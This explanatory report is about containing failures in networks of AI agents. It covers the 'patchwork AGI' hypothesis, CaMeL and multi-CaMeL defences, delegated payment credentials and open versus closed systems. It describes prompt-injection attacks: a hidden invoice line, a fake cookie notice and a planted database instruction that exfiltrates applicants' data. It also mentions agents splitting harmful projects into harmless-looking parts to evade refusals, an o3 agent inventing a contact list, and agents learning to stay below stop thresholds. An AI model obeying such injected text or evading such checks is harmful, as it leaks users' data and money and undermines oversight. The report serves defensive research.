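Groups of agents might also be able to do things that none of their members can. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that safety researchers should take this possibility seriously. They write that most AI safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, will arrive as a single system. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general capability first appears in a group of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and different tools.

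Suppose a harmful project requires expert legal analysis, new software and control of a bank account, and three agents can each supply only one of these. None could carry out the project alone, but the group may succeed if the agents can find each other and exchange tasks through a protocol such as A2A. A developer who tested each agent separately for dangerous capabilities would miss what the group can do. Training each agent to refuse harmful requests might not help either, because each part of a harmful project can look harmless by itself.

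Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore want safety work to cover networks as well as single agents. They propose "sandbox economies", in which agents trade under market rules and human oversight, with limited or no contact with the outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the same term more broadly. It points out that if nobody designs such an economy and its boundary is completely open, the agents are taking part in the existing human economy.

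Some evidence suggests that groups of agents can organise themselves. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Riedl in which agents told to consider what others might do settled into stable, specialised roles that nobody had assigned. In another experiment, by Ashery and colleagues, populations of agents developed shared conventions and collective biases. Neither result shows that a group became generally capable when its members were not.

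The main objection to the hypothesis is that individual models still have the strongest capabilities and account for most documented failures. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement in agents to how developers train the underlying models. In the scaling study from December 2025, adding agents helped little once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks.

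Anthropic's study gives mixed support to this reply. In one test, a group had to combine facts that different members held, which a patchwork AGI would have to do well. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, accuracy ranged from 17% to about 85% depending on the model, so the individual model clearly mattered a great deal. But the result also suggests that groups may get better at pooling what they know as their members improve, which would make the hypothesis more plausible.

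Many group failures also begin with one model. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a workspace. In 2025, one of these agents, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The group turned a small error into days of wasted work, but a more reliable model might not have made the error.

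Known failures are a weak guide to how often groups of agents fail. Reid and colleagues note that companies rarely publish failures they catch internally, and few of the companies they consulted had connected their agents.

The reply is also stronger against the claim about capability than against the claim that aligning single models would not be enough. This second claim could be true even if a patchwork AGI never appears. For example, the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations had no general intelligence, and each could do its own job correctly while drivers paid more.

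## What can contain failures in an open system, and who can apply it

Each company can decide what its own agents read, what they may do and whom they deal with, but it cannot test or repair a network that it only partly owns. Other measures work only if a group of companies adopts them together, and some need public infrastructure that does not exist yet.

| Who has to act | To prevent a failure | To stop it from travelling | To recover |
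|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Plan each task before the agent reads outside text; have a person approve large payments | Separate agents' contexts, tools and memories; give each agent few permissions | Keep checkpoints; stop agents that exceed a time or spending limit |
| A group with shared rules | Agree on what terms mean; test all the agents together | Narrow the authority at each handoff; check for revocation before acting | Join the logs; allow a cancellation period; settle liability in advance |
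| Standards bodies and operators of public infrastructure | Sign tools; issue identities that anyone can check | Withdraw bad tools and credentials everywhere | Share incident reports; coordinate a halt |

### Isolation and least authority

Isolation means separating the parts of a system so that information and authority pass between them only in ways the designer has allowed. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the boundaries between an agent and its users, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents, and the outside environment.

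They describe each connection by a contract that limits trust, authority, capabilities and access to stored information. Crossing a boundary is harmless as long as the transfer stays within the contract. For example, the account-checking service is allowed to report whether an account belongs to a supplier. If it also reports that the payment doesn't need a manager's approval, and the assistant acts on that, the assistant is giving the service's data authority that the contract doesn't allow.

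Least authority means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. The invoice company could let one agent read invoices but not pay, and let another pay registered suppliers but not read email. Hostile text in an invoice would then reach an agent that cannot move money itself. Reid and colleagues also suggest letting agents work with placeholders instead of real account numbers or birth dates. Separate software inserts the real values at the end, after checking that the recipient is allowed to have them.

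The same principle applies to how long agents run. An agent that starts helpers should be able to shut them all down, and each helper should have a time limit in case the shutdown signal never arrives.

These limits work whether or not the model detects an attack, which is why a sandbox stopped the OpenClaw worm completely while written warnings only made it less successful.

Shared memory is harder to isolate because its purpose is to let one agent use what another has learned. Suppose the agent that reads invoices saves a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. The company deletes that agent's temporary workspace after the task, but the note remains, and a month later the agent that makes payments treats it as one of the company's own records. The company could label the note as a supplier's unconfirmed claim, but a model that later summarises the memory may drop the label, turning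 "the supplier says its account has changed" into "the account has changed".

Jing and colleagues conclude that rollback becomes much harder once a compromise reaches shared memory. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory would remove a false note, but also every legitimate change made since. It would not undo payments or correct copies that other agents have made. Researchers have studied recovery from such corruption less systematically than attacks through users or outside content.

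### CaMeL, step by step

Least authority limits what an agent can do after hostile text has misled it. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is meant to keep that text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside text, and a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools.

Suppose an employee asks the invoice assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice if it matches the order.

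1. The planning model writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts an order number and an amount, looks up the order, compares the amounts, takes the account number from the supplier register, and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns the fact in a fixed form, such as a number.
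4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the company's policies, which are pieces of code that allow or deny the call. One policy might deny any payment to an account number that came from an email.

If the invoice contains a hidden line saying that the order check does not apply, the quarantined model may read it, but the check is already in the program, so the line cannot remove it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow a plan made from the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text may affect which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new branch.

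The "other trusted information" includes tool descriptions. This is reasonable in a closed framework because the operator chose every tool. But if a stranger wrote a tool's description, hostile instructions in it would reach the planning model directly, and the guarantee would not cover them.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An attacker who can't add a step may still corrupt the data in an existing one. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that reads messages in a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him the time of a meeting. A planted message could replace Bob's address with the attacker's. CaMeL relies on its tags and policies to catch this.

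Those policies evaluate one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every open security ticket must eventually be closed". A plan that lacks a required approval may also run for a long time before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore translate the whole program into a simplified map of its possible paths and check the map before any tool runs. Because the map only approximates loops, the check may reject some safe plans.

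Attackers can also influence which branch of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. Their plans often included closing a cookie notice if one appeared. An attacker could put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent would click through to the attacker's website without leaving its plan. The paper tests defences that compare several sources of evidence, such as the screenshot and the page's code, but these offer no guarantee.

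Some requests defeat the separation altogether. In tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, which in effect gave the file's author permission to choose the agent's actions. The planning model wrote a loop that could run whichever tool the file named, and two attacks succeeded this way with policies switched off.

### What CaMeL costs

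CaMeL completes fewer tasks because the planning model has to decide what to do before it sees any data. If a supplier writes that an invoice replaces two earlier ones, an ordinary agent can look them up, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for this. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies such context-dependent tasks as a general weakness of defences that isolate the planner.

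Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drawback as comparatively modest in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Later tests by other researchers are less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defence. The SecureClaw researchers had an interest in the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to run it.

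*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences against newly written attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence. With CaMeL, 2.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, another defence, 7.5% succeeded but the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All of these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks.

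Policies account for some of CaMeL's security and some of the drop in completed tasks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with policies, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it, without policies, with five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model has to write code for handling results it has no access to.

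Tasks done on a screen require much longer plans. The plans in Foerster and colleagues' system averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

Some newer models already resist many known attacks without CaMeL. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5. But the researchers warn that this result may reflect which attacks the benchmark included, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

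### Secure agents can still form an insecure team

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to each of three agents: an orchestrator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

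The first two agents followed their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted text, into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treats its instructions as trusted, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a more general result about hierarchies of at least two agents in which some tool returns untrusted data. If the agents can use one result in a later call, some user request will let untrusted data into an agent's instructions. An agent with a subordinate can put a tool's output into the subordinate's instructions. An agent with a superior but no subordinate can return the output, and the superior can then include it in a second request.

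Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The instruction might be "send the recipient the provided content", with the recipient's name and the text held in the variables. Only the instruction reaches the receiving agent's planning model, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. The interpreter can miss some indirect ways data influences an instruction, so the current software does not fully provide the theoretical guarantee.

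The method is also designed for a hierarchy in which every agent follows the same protocol. The invoice company could protect its own planning model by treating everything the supplier's agent sends as data, but it can't make the supplier's agent do the same. Negotiation is also a poor fit for a fixed plan, because the assistant's next step should depend on the other side's answer.

### One payment authority, three agents

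When agents belong to different companies, each company needs to know whose agent is making a request and what that agent may do. In a group with shared rules, the members can keep a common list that links every running agent to a named principal.

Delegated authority should also narrow at each handoff. Otherwise, an agent without permission to do something can get it done by asking an agent that has permission, a problem known as the confused deputy. Suppose a finance officer lets the invoice assistant pay registered suppliers up to $5,000 today. The assistant negotiates the $4,400 invoice down to $4,312 and hands the payment to a second agent, which passes it to the bank's agent.

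| Holder | What it may do | Limit | Expires | May delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice assistant | Pay registered suppliers | $5,000 | 17:00 | Yes |
| Company's payment agent | Pay this supplier's registered account | $4,312 | 11:00 | Yes, to the bank |
| Bank's agent | Make this one payment | $4,312 | 10:15 | No |

Each credential carries its issuer's digital signature and refers to the previous credential, so the bank can check the chain back to the finance officer. The lowest limit and the earliest expiry in the chain apply. If hostile text causes the payment agent to issue a credential for $9,000, the bank should reject it, because that agent could delegate authority to spend only $4,312.

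As with the customer compensation payments, individual limits don't control the total. The assistant could issue two credentials for $4,312 each unless the company reserves the money when it issues the first. Reserving that amount leaves $688 for the rest of the day.

After learning at 10:05 that someone has broken into the supplier's email, the finance officer revokes the assistant's authority. The bank's credential doesn't expire until 10:15, so the payment can still go through if the bank checks only signatures and dates. The bank will refuse the payment if it also checks whether anyone has revoked a credential in the chain. When the revocation service is offline, the bank has to choose between delaying legitimate payments and risking a fraudulent one.

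Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every important action and interrupting agents when their permissions change. Short-lived credentials help where revocation is unreliable, but a task that runs for days must then keep getting new ones.

Narrowing an agent's authority mainly stops a failure from spreading and limits the loss. It would not stop a $4,312 payment to a false account that someone had already entered in the supplier register.

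### Shared logs and agreed liability

If the money goes to the wrong account, the company and the bank can combine their signed logs. Shared identities would let investigators follow the payment from the finance officer's approval to the bank. Tags that record the source of each piece of data could help them find where the false account number came from, much as claim tracing does within one team.

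Competitors may not want each other to see their prices or customers. Cryptographic methods can sometimes prove a single fact, such as that a buyer has enough money, without revealing the rest.

Participants can use their contract to settle who pays for a loss, since a log doesn't determine this. They can assign responsibilities, name an arbitrator, and agree on what counts as evidence and how long either side has to cancel. They might agree, for example, that whoever issues a credential is liable for losses within its limit, but that the bank is liable if it pays after the credential is revoked. This would give the issuer a reason to set low limits and the bank a reason to check for revocation. Such an agreement would also help when several reasonable actions together caused a loss and no single agent was at fault.

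A group can require measures that individual members would rather avoid. For example, a marketplace can make sellers share monitoring data and can automatically suspend their agents when prices suggest collusion. Reid and colleagues advise keeping some thresholds for automatic stops secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

### What only public infrastructure can provide

In an open environment, nobody can make a stranger's agent join a scheme or sign a contract. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that an open network of agents needs standard protocols, registration and discovery, checks on shared resources, and governance. MCP and A2A provide much of what is needed for standard protocols, and some of the rest exists only in separate pieces.

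For identity, for example, Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards for decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials mature, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites automatically and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that someone controls a web address. An equivalent for agents would be more useful if it also confirmed which person or company was responsible, which is harder to automate. It would also need to tell everyone promptly when it withdrew a credential.

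Reputation systems depend on identity too. If one owner can register a thousand agents, those agents can recommend each other.

Other infrastructure would help contain failures. Tool publishers could sign each release, and registries could tell every user when a release is withdrawn. Deng and colleagues want monitoring to follow whole chains of delegation, so that operators can see who delegated what and quarantine a suspicious agent or service. Stopping a failure that has spread across several registries and marketplaces would require their operators to act together. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought these operators together for this, and that it was unclear whether an operator who ordered a halt would have legal protection.

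### Standards and official guidance

Publishing a standard does not make it binding. Even MCP's mandatory rules apply only to developers who choose to follow MCP. Anyone can post a draft at the IETF, so the 2026 drafts on agent identity and MCP security are proposals that may never become standards.

Governments have published guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Reid and colleagues recommend Singapore's framework and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate released with partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). They list both as guidance on governing single agents, which is necessary but not sufficient for governing networks. They also cite Singapore's framework to support several measures for groups of agents, including tracing data to its source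 and mapping what crosses organisational boundaries.

| Work | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A specifications | Published and in use | Developers who choose to follow them |
| IETF proposals on agent identity and MCP security | Drafts from 2026 | Nobody |
| Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials | Mature standards, but without a widely trusted issuer for agents | Those who adopt them |
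| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance from 2026 | Nobody; voluntary |
| Five Eyes guidance on agentic AI | Guidance from 2026 | Nobody; voluntary |

Companies can adopt some of this work before anyone requires it. For example, their agents can identify themselves in the headers of web requests and carry verifiable credentials that other adopters can check. This helps only when the other party does the same, so each company gains little until many others join.

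### The case for staying closed

A company that keeps its agents in a closed framework does not have to wait for any of this, because it has no unknown counterparties. Multi-CaMeL is much easier to apply when one operator controls every agent. Responsibility is also simpler, because customers and regulators know which organisation to hold to account.

A closed system is a reasonable choice for tasks that gain little from outside agents, such as answering customers' questions from a handbook. Companies can give the agents in a closed system very few tools and test them against hostile users. This makes the agents safer but less able to solve unusual problems.

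If the invoice company closed its system, it would lose the outside service that checks bank accounts, which might have caught a fraud. It would still have to read invoices from outsiders.

A closed system can also make a company dependent on one supplier. If the same firm provides the models, tools, identities and logs, one flaw may affect every agent at once, and the people best placed to find it work for the firm that made it. Changing supplier may be expensive, so the firm can raise prices or withdraw features. If most companies rely on the same few closed systems, the owners of those systems can decide which other businesses may reach their customers.

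### The case for openness

Open connections let a company choose the best tool or agent for each job and replace one that fails. They also allow independent checks. For example, a bank-account service that serves many companies may recognise a fraudulent account that the invoice company has never seen. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the banking network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. That trial took place under common rules, so it is better evidence for cooperation between organisations than for connecting to strangers.

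Openness also makes it easier for newcomers to compete. A small company that follows a public protocol can offer its agent to customers without getting permission from a large platform.

These benefits are not guaranteed. Competing agents may still share a model and its errors. Power can also become concentrated in an open network. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent with a good reputation may attract more business, which earns it more good reports, even if its work is no longer better than its rivals'. And a careless owner's agent can pass an attack to people who never chose to deal with it.

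A company can make a different choice for each task. It could let its agent collect price quotes from strangers, because a bad quote does little harm and a person can ignore it, but let it pay only suppliers under contract. Reid and colleagues recommend writing such choices into a policy that states which counterparties an agent may deal with, how much it may risk, what proof it needs first and when it must withdraw.
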